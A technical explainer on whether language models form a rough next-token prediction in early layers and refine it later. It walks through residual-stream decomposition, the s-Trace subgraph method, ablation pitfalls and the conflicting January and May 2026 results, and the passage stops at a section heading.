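# Do language models make a rough prediction early and refine it later? The evidence for two phases in transformer computation

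## How a transformer builds a prediction, and what the two-phase claim says

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all of these models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers. In ordinary use every layer runs for every token, even when the next word is obvious.

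Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, studies what the individual layers contribute. One proposal is that the network works in two phases, where a small part of it, mostly in the early layers, is enough to determine the most likely next word, and the rest adjusts the probabilities of the other words. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of how a transformer turns a text into a list of probabilities.

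### From text to probabilities

A transformer starts by converting each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. It looks these vectors up in an embedding matrix, which holds one for each token in the vocabulary. From then on it keeps one vector per token position, and each layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

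Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. In "Marie Curie was born in", an attention head working at the position of "in" can bring over information from the position of "Curie". It does so in two steps:

- It computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one. Learned matrices turn the current vector into a "query" and each candidate vector into a "key", and the dot product of query and key gives a score. A function called softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.
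- It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by further learned matrices, scales the result by the weight, and adds everything to the residual stream at the current position.

These models are "decoder-only", which means that an attention head can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The head's output is a sum over source positions, so we can split it into a separate vector for each one. The two-phase result depends on counting these vectors individually.

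The second part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the vector by the output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Modern models also normalise the input of each attention block and each MLP.

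### The final vector is a sum

Write *e* for the embedding at the last position, *a*₁ for the combined output of the attention heads in layer 1, *m*₁ for the output of its MLP, and so on up to layer *n*. The vector that comes out of the last layer is

*h* = *e* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + *a*₂ + *m*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

If we ignore normalisation, the logit of a token is the dot product of *h* with that token's column in the output matrix. A dot product distributes over a sum, so every logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this out in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For example, if "Paris" has a logit of 12, one attention head may have added 3 and an MLP may have subtracted 1.

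Even the first term gives a crude prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which passes the embedding straight to the output matrix. It has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct term, which supplies word-pair statistics that the other components leave out.

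Removing one term from the sum changes the scale of all the others, because final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole of *h*. Ferrando and colleagues treat this divisor as a constant, which is reasonable for describing a normal run of the model but riskier when an experimenter deletes most of the terms. Deleting an early term also alters many later ones, because later layers compute their outputs from the stream it was added to. The MLP in layer 20, for example, computes its output from a stream that contains everything the first 19 layers added.

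A large contribution from an early layer may be gone by the end if a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons write the negative of what an earlier component wrote, which clears space in the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the stream as accumulating "monotonically" across depth.

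### Many short paths, or many small corrections

The additive stream in transformers comes from residual networks, an earlier design for image recognition. The two-phase claim is based on two ideas about those networks.

The first comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each block of a residual network adds its output to its input, so the signal can either go through the block or skip it. Suppose block one multiplies its input by 2, block two multiplies its input by 3, and the input is 1. After block one the stream holds 1 + 2 = 3, and after block two it holds 3 + 9 = 12. One can reach the same 12 by adding up four paths: 1 for skipping both blocks, 2 for going through the first only, 3 for the second only, and 6 for both. With *n* blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. Real blocks are nonlinear, though. For three of them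 the output is

*y*₃ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)) + *f*₃(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)))

and the nested terms do not separate into independent pieces as they do in the example with plain numbers. The paths are real as routes through the network, but their effects do not simply add up.

Whether the paths depend on one another has to be tested by experiment. Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks to classify small photographs, then deleted blocks one at a time. Apart from the few blocks that shrink the image, no deletion had a noticeable effect. In VGG, a conventional network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten random blocks from the residual network leaves about a thousandth of its paths, but the error rate was still only around 0.2. The researchers concluded that the network behaves like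 a collection of shallower networks. If this is also true of language models, a prediction might depend on a small subset of paths, and those paths need not pass through the layers evenly.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, read the same sum as a series of corrections. Let *F* be what a block adds to the vector *h*, and let *g* be the gradient of the training loss at *h*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When *F* is small,

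loss(*h* + *F*) ≈ loss(*h*) + *F* · *g*

Training lowers the loss, so it encourages blocks whose output points against *g*. Each block then acts roughly like one step of gradient descent on the vector, not on the network's weights. Their measurements on image classifiers support this, since the cosine between *F* and the gradient was negative for all blocks and more negative for the higher ones.

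They also found something that resembles two phases. In two of their four architectures, the first few blocks changed the vector drastically, the first by up to twice the vector's length, and performance collapsed when these blocks were removed. Higher blocks made small changes, and most could be removed with little loss. The contrast was much weaker in the other two architectures, which have extra processing layers between groups of blocks. The lower blocks in these experiments built a representation of the image. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not claim that those blocks already held a rough version of the answer, which is the stronger claim that people now propose for language models.

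### Getting the top token right, and getting the distribution right

"Rough prediction" needs a measure. The one at the centre of the two-phase work is total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions,

δ(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*v*) − *Q*(*v*)|

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

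Take a text that breaks off at "She put the book on the", and pretend that the vocabulary has five tokens.

| Next token | Full model | Approximation | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| table | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.400 |
| shelf | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| desk | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| bed | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The differences sum to 0.80, so the distance is 0.40. "Table" is the most probable token in both columns, so software that always picks the most probable token would write the same word from either one. Software that samples from the probabilities would write something other than "table" half the time from the full model and one time in ten from the approximation.

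An approximation can also be close to the model's distribution and still get the top token wrong. If a model gives 0.31 and 0.29 to its two leading tokens and an approximation swaps those values, the distance is only 0.02, but the top token is wrong. Whether this can happen depends on the gap between the two leading probabilities. An approximation at distance δ can lower the top token's probability by at most δ and raise a rival's by at most δ, so the top token stays the same if δ is less than half the gap. In the table the gap is 0.30, so any approximation closer than 0.15 must rank "table" first. Beyond 0.15 it may or may not, and the approximation in the table does so at 0.40. Recovering the top token is therefore often much easier than recovering the distribution, especially when the model is confident.

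A component can also change the distribution substantially without changing the ranking. Doubling every logit of the full model in the table keeps the five words in the same order but raises the probability of "table" from 0.50 to about 0.77, a distance of 0.27. Some of the changes later layers make could be of this kind.

### The claim, and two meanings of "early"

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, studied ten openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treat a model as a graph in which each edge is an additive contribution, either the stream carried forward from one step to the next, an MLP output, or what one attention head moves from one position to another. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million such edges when it processes 100 tokens. For each text, they keep a chosen fraction of the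 edges, set the others to zero, and measure how much the output differs from the full model's. They call the remaining subgraph a trace.

Their claim has three parts. First, a small subgraph is enough to recover the most probable next tokens. About 0.1% of the edges, some 5,000 in the example just given, recovers the most likely one. Second, this subgraph, the minimal core, lies mostly in early layers, with about 80% of its edges in the early and early-middle ones. Third, later layers, and increasingly attention, refine the rest of the distribution. The error falls steeply while the trace grows from about 0.01% to 1% of the graph (the construction phase) and slowly after that (the refinement phase).

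They chose total variation distance over the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence because Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit and small differences among very improbable tokens can dominate it. The choice is sensible, but it means "the full distribution" here is in practice the part that carries most of the probability. One piece of the third part also deserves less weight, because attention accounts for over 99% of the edges in the full graph. A trace much larger than 1% of that graph therefore has to consist mostly of attention edges, whatever they contribute to the prediction.

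"Early" can mean either close to the input or among the first edges to join the trace. The procedure starts at the model's final output and works backwards, so the first edges to join are in late layers. Kervadec and colleagues find that traces below 0.01% of the graph consist almost entirely of final layers. Early layers join as the trace grows, and their share peaks at around 0.1% of the graph. The two phases are ranges of trace size, not blocks of layers or stages in the model's running time, and the full model never computes the 0.1% version before the rest.

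The claim is therefore weaker than it sounds. A subgraph made up mostly of early-layer edges still produces its prediction at the output, and it uses some later-layer edges to do so. The result could be true even if the residual stream a third of the way through the model doesn't yet contain anything that should be called a prediction.

Three kinds of evidence bear on that doubt. Traces show how few contributions are enough to reproduce an output. Decoding methods turn the stream at an intermediate layer into a next-token distribution. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used one such method and found that these distributions tend to converge smoothly on the final one. Removal experiments skip whole layers and measure the damage. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use this evidence in *Do Language Models Use Their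 Depth Efficiently?* to argue that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction.

The trace evidence is the newest of the three, but earlier work by four of the same five researchers complicates it. A few months before, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of graph and the same distance, but a different rule for choosing edges. It reported that the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, "with no hint of a phase transition". The result therefore depends a good deal on how one picks the edges.

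## How a small subgraph is extracted from a model

There are too many subgraphs of a given size to search directly for the best one. The example model from the previous section has about 5 million edges on a text of 100 tokens, and the number of ways to choose 5,000 of them has about 17,000 digits. Kervadec and colleagues approximate the best choice with a method they call s-Trace, where *s* is the number of edges to keep. They run the model once on the text and score every edge by the size of the vector it carries. A search then works backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edge it can reach until it has *s* edges. They then run the model again with all the other edges set to zero and compare the two outputs.

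### The graph and its edges

At each token position the graph has two nodes per layer. One is the residual stream just after the attention heads have added to it, and the other is the stream just after the MLP has. Two edges enter the second node, one for the stream carried forward and one for the MLP output. The first node receives one edge for the stream and one for every combination of attention head and source position. At the 100th token, with 32 attention heads per layer, that makes 3,201 edges.

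For 100 tokens, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, Kervadec and colleagues give a total of 5,022,103 edges. One can rebuild the figure:

- An attention head can draw on 1 position at the first token, 2 at the second and so on, which makes 5,050 pairs of source and target. With 32 attention heads in each of 31 layers, that is 5,009,600 edges. In the last layer only the final position affects the prediction, so this layer adds just 32 × 100 = 3,200. The total is 5,012,800 attention edges.
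- Each of the 31 layers has 100 MLP edges and the last layer has one, for a total of 3,101.
- Every MLP edge has two residual edges to go with it, one for each half of the layer, which makes 6,202.

Attention edges therefore account for 99.8% of the graph. Their number grows with the square of the text's length, while the other two kinds grow only in proportion to it. The same arithmetic for other lengths gives:

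| Tokens | Attention edges | MLP and residual edges | Edges in a trace of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,266,400 | 4,653 | 1,271 |
| 100 | 5,012,800 | 9,303 | 5,022 |
| 200 | 19,945,600 | 18,603 | 19,964 |

The amount of computation in "0.1% of the edges" therefore depends on the length of the prompt. At 200 tokens, it is enough to include every MLP and residual edge in the graph, with more than a thousand edges left over. At 50 tokens, it covers about a quarter of the MLP and residual edges. The texts in the study average 40 words, which puts them near the top row, and the same percentage may not apply to a prompt of several thousand tokens.

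### Scoring the edges

The importance of an edge is its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its vector) divided by the sum of the L1 norms of all edges entering the same node:

*I*(*e*) = ‖*v*ₑ‖₁ / Σ ‖*v*ₑ′‖₁

If the residual stream enters a node with a norm of 80 and the MLP adds a vector with a norm of 20, the residual edge scores 0.8 and the MLP edge scores 0.2. The scores at each node sum to 1.

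An edge's score therefore depends partly on how many other edges share its node. An MLP edge shares its node with one other edge, while an attention edge may share its node with 3,200. A typical attention edge will score much lower than a typical MLP edge, even when a layer's attention heads add as much in total as its MLP. The search will favour MLP edges because the graph divides attention more finely.

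Depth may matter in a similar way. If the residual stream grows as layers add to it, an MLP output of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the total in a late layer than in an early one. A late component's output would then have to be larger to get the same score.

### The search, with a toy example

The search, a greedy best-first search, keeps a list of edges it could add next, sorted by score. At the start, this list holds only the edges that enter the final node, which is the last token's vector after the last layer. Each time the search adds an edge to the subgraph, it also adds to the list all the edges that enter that edge's starting node.

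Suppose two edges enter the final node, a residual edge with a score of 0.8 and an edge from the last layer's MLP with a score of 0.2. The search takes the residual edge, which opens the node below. Suppose that node has a residual edge with a score of 0.6 and two attention edges with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The list now contains 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the search takes the 0.6 residual edge next. That opens another node one layer further down, which probably has a high-scoring residual edge of its own. The search will keep descending, without adding the last layer's MLP, as long as it finds edges that score above 0.2.

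The search can follow residual edges all the way down to the embedding before turning back for the late MLP, because it compares scores directly instead of multiplying them along the path. Multiplying would give a rough estimate of how much of the final vector came by a given route. The first two residual edges would then count as 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If every node further down also had a residual edge of 0.6, the next two would count as about 0.29 and 0.17, and the search would turn back for the late MLP after three steps.

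Connectivity also favors early layers. When the search adds an attention edge in layer 20 that draws on the word "Curie", it can reach the nodes at that word's position from layer 19 down to the embedding. It can reach later layers there only by adding an attention edge from higher up. Every position in the trace must connect to the bottom of the graph to contribute anything about its word, but few need to include the top. This is partly a fact about transformers, since work done at an earlier position has no effect unless a later layer moves it to the last one. Still, early layers would predominate to some extent in any trace of this kind, whatever the model had learned.

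A trace also has a minimum useful size. Any route from an embedding to the output of a 32-layer model crosses 64 edges, two per layer, which is 0.005% of the edges in a graph for 50 tokens. A smaller trace cannot carry information from the text to the output, so it must fail however well the search chose its edges. The smallest traces in the study have 0.001% of the edges, well below this minimum.

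### Running the model on the trace

To test a trace, Kervadec and colleagues multiply each edge's vector by 1 if the edge belongs to the trace and by 0 if it doesn't, then compute the model's output as usual. They measure the total variation distance between the resulting output distribution and the full model's.

The remaining components produce different outputs than they did in the full run, because the residual stream they compute from now lacks most of the earlier contributions. The attention weights also change, since the queries and keys come from that stream. The scores are based on vectors from the full run, while the test measures what the same components do with these reduced inputs.

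The researchers did this at 26 trace sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the edges, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. They discarded passages that caused memory or numerical errors, which left at least 4,275 for each of the ten models. They collected about 1.3 million traces in total.

The test takes most of the computing time. For a 13-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, scoring 100 passages took a little over two hours, the search took 50 minutes, and the test's masked runs took 32 hours, or about 44 seconds each.

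### Where the method comes from

s-Trace adapts a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed for explaining single predictions. They use a very similar graph and also work backwards from the output, but they keep every edge they reach whose importance exceeds a threshold, so the size of the result varies. Their importance score is different as well. For an edge with vector *z* entering a node with vector *y*, they compute

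proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *y*‖₁, 0)

and divide by the total over all edges entering the node. An edge scores highly if its vector is close to the node's final value.

Suppose a node receives (4, 0) from one edge and (−1, 1) from another, which sum to (3, 1). The first vector has a proximity of 4 − 2 = 2, and the second has a proximity of 4 − 4 = 0, even though it reduces the first coordinate from 4 to 3. By L1 norm, the two edges score 0.67 and 0.33. A search that uses proximity would drop the second edge and leave the uncorrected 4 in the masked run. Transformers do seem to have components that cancel earlier output, so this could be one reason why the norm worked better for reconstructing distributions.

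Ferrando and Voita compared the routes they extracted with circuits, the subgraphs that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for particular tasks. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the routes consisted largely of attention heads already known from the earlier research, plus several that were active on nearly every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. They did not test the routes by running the model on them. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used information flow routes alongside an older technique, also notes that the method tends to produce larger circuits with more generic components. That is a drawback for someone who wants to isolate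 one task, but not for Kervadec and colleagues, who want to reproduce everything that goes into an ordinary prediction.

The older technique, activation patching, replaces the output of one component with the output it had on a different, "corrupted" text and checks whether the prediction changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates this with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and goes through the edges from output to input, temporarily replacing each one. If the replacement increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

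ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges when tested on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These edges are 0.2% of the graph, but the resemblance to the minimal core means little, because the 32,000 edges connect whole components without separate edges for each token position, and the 68 only have to account for a preference for larger numbers.

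Patching measures causal effects directly, unlike the norm of a vector, but its results still depend a good deal on the researcher's choices. Conmy and colleagues found their results very sensitive to the corrupted text and the measure of success, and in one case to the order in which they tested the edges. ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the correct answer. Ferrando and Voita repeated the number task with their own method and found that the contrast text could determine the result. The attention heads for "greater than" stood out when they compared the original prompts with prompts whose first year ended in 00, but not when it ended in 01, because the model then still has to avoid 00.

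Two later approaches search for the subgraph with less computation. Ferrando and Voita describe Syed, Rager and Conmy's attribution patching as an approximation to activation patching, and Kervadec and colleagues describe Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning as a gradient-based method.

Kervadec and colleagues give several reasons for not using any of these. Patching needs a corrupted version of each text. In the task with names, one can change the names, but an arbitrary sentence from Wikipedia has no obvious corrupted counterpart. Patching also aims to find small circuits for one task, whereas they want to follow the error as the subgraph grows from 0.001% of the graph to nearly all of it. Finally, at 44 seconds per run, testing each of 5 million edges separately would take about seven years for a single text.

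These are good reasons. The paper also gives a weaker one, that many interpretability studies, including some that use patching, lack causal rigour. That may be true, but it doesn't make the norm a better measure of importance.

### Does the search find good edges?

A component can write a large vector that no later component uses, and a small vector can change which of two words the model predicts. Kervadec and colleagues concede that a vector's magnitude does not guarantee its causal importance. Their earlier *Sparse or Dense?*, which used unnormalised norms, warned that the edges with the largest vectors are often not enough to reproduce the output.

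The masked run is itself an intervention, so if a trace of 5,000 edges reproduces the most likely token, those edges are enough, however they were found. A poor score can only make the trace larger than necessary, so the measured size of the minimal core is an upper limit. The claim that the core is mostly in early layers depends more on the score and the search, because a better method might find a smaller subgraph with a different mix of layers and components.

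Four checks test the quality of the traces. In the first, the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers but let the search take residual and MLP edges before any attention edge. This is a fairly strong baseline because, in a 32-layer model, it needs only 96 edges to collect every residual and MLP contribution at the last position, which amounts to running the model there without attention. s-Trace still reached the same error with fewer edges at every size. This shows that the norm selects edges much better than chance, but not how close it comes to the best selection.

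They also tried other scores: the L2 norm, the L1 norm relative to the node's own vector, a version of Ferrando and Voita's proximity, and the cosine similarity between an edge's vector and the node's. Scores that measure size generally gave lower errors than those that measure direction, and the L1 norm matched or beat every other score.

In a third check, the researchers reversed the test by removing the trace and keeping everything else. They also kept the residual edges, since cutting those would obviously ruin the output. Removing the attention and MLP edges of the smallest traces had little effect, but once the trace exceeded about 0.01% of the graph, removing it led to very high error. They conclude that these edges are necessary as well as sufficient. The evidence supports this for the trace as a whole, but not for each edge in it. Removing the same number of large vectors from outside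 the trace would be a useful control, because a model might break down whenever it loses that much of its stream.

The last check used centred kernel alignment to compare internal representations on 1,000 passages in OLMo2-7B, an openly available model. This measure is close to 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs in similar ways. As the traces grew from 0.01% to 1% of the graph, their representations approached the full model's smoothly and then levelled off. The random baseline's representations fell into two unrelated groups, with a sudden change at 1%. The researchers take this as a sign that s-Trace captures something real about the model. The result is consistent with larger traces building on smaller ones, but it doesn't show whether another set of edges would behave the same way.

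### What setting edges to zero does

When a trace keeps 0.1% of the edges, the masked run sets the other 99.9% to zero. This removes what those edges contributed, but it may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Replacing a component's output can have two effects, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Imagine a component that writes 8 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. Setting its output to zero deletes the information about number. It also spoofs later layers by giving them a value they never received in training, and they may respond strangely. Setting the output to 10 would delete the same information but disturb later layers less.

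Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No constant carries information about the text, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing, in which the replacement itself disturbs the rest of the model. They compared methods on the task with names in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage that zero did. Replacing the output with its average over many texts did much less damage than zero, but the best constant did only a third as much damage as the average. By their reasoning, most of a component's apparent importance under zeroing comes from this disturbance.

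These figures are for single components in a small model, whereas a trace removes millions of edges at once. If the effect carries over, zeroing makes small traces look worse than they are. That would strengthen the claim that 0.1% is enough for the top token. It would weaken the interpretation of larger traces, because some of their improvement could come from returning the stream to its normal range rather than from new information about the next word. Using constants instead of zeros could make small traces look better than they are, because the constants could favour common words in every text and so supply a reasonable guess that the trace had not computed.

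Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with activations from corrupted inputs. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros but got poor results with corrupted inputs.

Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried a milder form of removal for attention. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three positions and the trace keeps only the first. In the main method, that edge keeps its weight of 0.5 and the other half disappears. In the milder form, they mask the other positions before the softmax, so the remaining weight rises to 1 and the head still writes a vector of roughly normal size. They say the results were consistent with the main ones but give no figures. The check also leaves the MLPs untouched, and a head that loses all its edges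 has no weight left to redistribute. They leave replacement by averages to future work, for technical reasons.

### Whether there is only one such subgraph

Even a masked run that perfectly reproduced the model's behaviour would show only that one set of edges is enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such a circuit is usually the only one. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

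Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues caution that these are toy networks and that large language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should have to show it.

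There is also evidence of redundancy in language models. When researchers remove an important attention head, other heads often contribute more to compensate, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its survey of open problems. The third check above rules out a complete second route to the same prediction in the rest of the graph, unless the zeros themselves disrupted that route. If such a route had been intact, removing the trace should have done little harm. Alternative routes that share some edges with the trace remain possible.

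Most recent work on the question tests whether a circuit found on one set of prompts also holds for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task and found that each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Better measurement may not remove this dependence on the examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from one input to the next even when causal effects are computed exactly, although this check was practical only in GPT-2 small and on two tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes the changes in circuits after rephrasing to the models themselves,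 which tend to use different circuits for differently worded prompts.

s-Trace avoids part of this problem because it extracts a new trace for every text and never has to claim that one circuit covers a whole task. If wording changes the computation, the traces can change with it. But the method always returns the same trace for the same text, so its output gives no idea of how many others would have worked. One could find out by extracting traces for the same text with several different scores and comparing which edges and layers they contain. The comparison of scores by Kervadec and colleagues looked at error instead. The nearest thing to such a test is their earlier paper, where a different rule for choosing edges changed the shape of the error curve itself.

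## How much of the prediction a small subgraph recovers

Kervadec and colleagues ran s-Trace on ten models from seven families: two sizes each of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and one model each from Llama 3.1, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi-4. The models are similar in size but differ in training, with 2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek and 36 trillion for Qwen3. For each of the 5,000 Wikipedia passages, the models predict only the next token. Every passage ends with a complete word or a punctuation mark, which excludes the easy cases where a model only has to finish a word.

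### The error curve

The error curves for all ten models have much the same shape. The error falls steeply as the subgraph grows from about 0.01% to 1% of the edges, and is low by that point.

The size axis of this curve is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the size of the trace by the same factor. In the example graph of 5 million edges, the steep part runs from about 500 edges to 50,000, and the slow part from 50,000 to 5 million. The two parts have the same width on the plot, but the slow part contains about a hundred times as many edges. An average edge in the steep part therefore adds much more to the recovered prediction, compared with one in the slow part, than the plot suggests.

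### What the top 1% and the top 50% contain

Total variation distance measures how much probability a trace puts in the wrong place, but not which tokens it gets right. To measure that, Kervadec and colleagues use nucleus reconstruction, named after a way of generating text called nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling picks each token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. For shares from 1% to 90%, the researchers look for the smallest trace that reproduces that part of the full model's distribution.

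In the earlier example, the full model gave "table" a probability of 0.50, "shelf" 0.20, "desk" 0.15, "floor" 0.10 and "bed" 0.05. Its nuclei are:

| Share of probability | Tokens in the nucleus |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | table |
| 50% | table |
| 60% | table, shelf |
| 80% | table, shelf, desk |
| 90% | table, shelf, desk, floor |

The top 1% of the probability mass is a single word here. For almost any text, it will contain only the most likely token, because that token needs a probability of just 0.01 to fill it.

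A trace with about 0.1% of the edges is enough to recover it, and one with about 1% recovers the top 40 to 60%. Once a trace has the top 10%, the share it recovers grows roughly with the logarithm of its number of edges, so each further 10 percentage points requires multiplying the number of edges by about the same factor. If that factor were 1.6, a model that needed 1% of its edges for the top 50% would need 1.6% for the top 60%, 2.6% for the top 70% and 6.6% for the top 90%.

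The figures in the middle of this range are hard to interpret because half of the probability can belong to one token or, when the model is uncertain, to hundreds. In the example, a trace that ranks "table" first has already recovered the top 50%, even if it has the other four words in the wrong order. So when the trace grows from 0.1% to 1% of the edges, the improvement on some texts comes from recovering the second and third most likely tokens, while on others it may come only from ranking the most likely token first.

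Nucleus reconstruction can also be strict, since a trace fails even the 1% test if it swaps two leading tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In their January paper, Kervadec and colleagues describe the measure as easier to interpret than total variation distance but less stable.

The figure of 0.1% is a typical size, and many texts need a larger trace. In their plot for Qwen3-14B, the researchers mark the median size for each nucleus. If 0.1% is such a median, a trace of that size gets the most likely token right on only about half of the texts. The researchers write that the minimal core "suffices for greedy decoding", in which software always picks the most probable token, but greedy decoding needs the right token at every step. If each token had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of ten tokens would match the full model's about once in a thousand attempts.

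Kervadec and colleagues set a higher standard, citing a nucleus of 60% as typical for generating high-quality text. They consider a trace with 1% of the edges good enough for such text, although it reaches 60% only at the top of its range.

They also conclude from the logarithmic growth that the rest of the distribution comes from "relatively independent computational paths" whose effects add up, but this doesn't follow. If the second-largest contribution is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on, their total grows with the logarithm of their number. Logarithmic growth suggests that contributions shrink at about this rate as the search proceeds, which they could do whether or not they depend on one another.

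### Is the minimal core the same for every text?

Kervadec and colleagues describe the minimal core as highly stable because many of the same components appear in it across different texts. A component is an attention head, an MLP or one layer's residual connection, regardless of token position. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequent 20% of components account for 80% of the edges in traces of this size.

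Some of this concentration comes from how the graph divides the model. About half the edges in the minimal core are residual or MLP edges, which belong to very few components. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 attention heads but only 32 MLPs and 64 residual steps. Fewer than a tenth of the components could therefore supply half of the edges on every text. Use of the attention heads must also be somewhat concentrated to reach 80%, but less so than the overall figure suggests. The same attention head may also connect different words in different traces.

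The researchers suggest 0.1% of the graph as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that could be faithful to the model. This rule is hard to apply to other studies because they count edges differently. *MechRL* (2026), in which a reinforcement-learning agent prunes GPT-2 small, uses the same coarse graph as ACDC, with about 32,000 edges. The same model has about 670,000 edges on a 100-token text in the kind of graph that s-Trace uses. The 0.1% rule therefore gives about 32 edges in the first graph and 670 in the second. *MechRL* also patches the excluded edges instead of setting them to zero.

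### The opposite result, four months earlier

In January 2026, four of the five researchers had published nearly the opposite result. For *Sparse or Dense?*, they extracted traces from 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and tested them in the same way. The error fell roughly in a straight line, with no sign of a phase transition. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with an average of 30% of the edges recovered between nothing and the top 20% of the probability mass. The researchers describe the top 20% as enough to produce at least the most likely token.

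OLMo 2 7B is also one of the ten models in the May paper, where about 0.1% of the edges is enough to recover the most likely token. The two trace sizes differ by a factor of 300. In January the researchers concluded that language models generally compute densely, and they questioned the assumption behind circuit research that small subgraphs perform most of the computation, but in May they reported "pervasive sparsity".

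The papers differ on how many edges are needed to recover the prediction, but both find that subgraphs recover the most likely token before the rest of the distribution. According to the January discussion, heavy pruning often preserves only this token and flattens the other probabilities. Both papers also find that texts that require large traces in one model tend to require them in others.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
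| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Texts | 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 20 words | 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words |
| Score for an edge | Norm of its vector, according to the printed formula | Norm of its vector divided by the total for all edges entering the node |
| Selection | Every edge the search can reach that scores above a threshold (15 thresholds) | The best edge the search can reach, until the trace is full (26 sizes) |
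| Size axis | Linear | Logarithmic |
| Most likely token | About 30% of edges in OLMo 2 7B | About 0.1% of edges |

### Which difference could explain the reversal?

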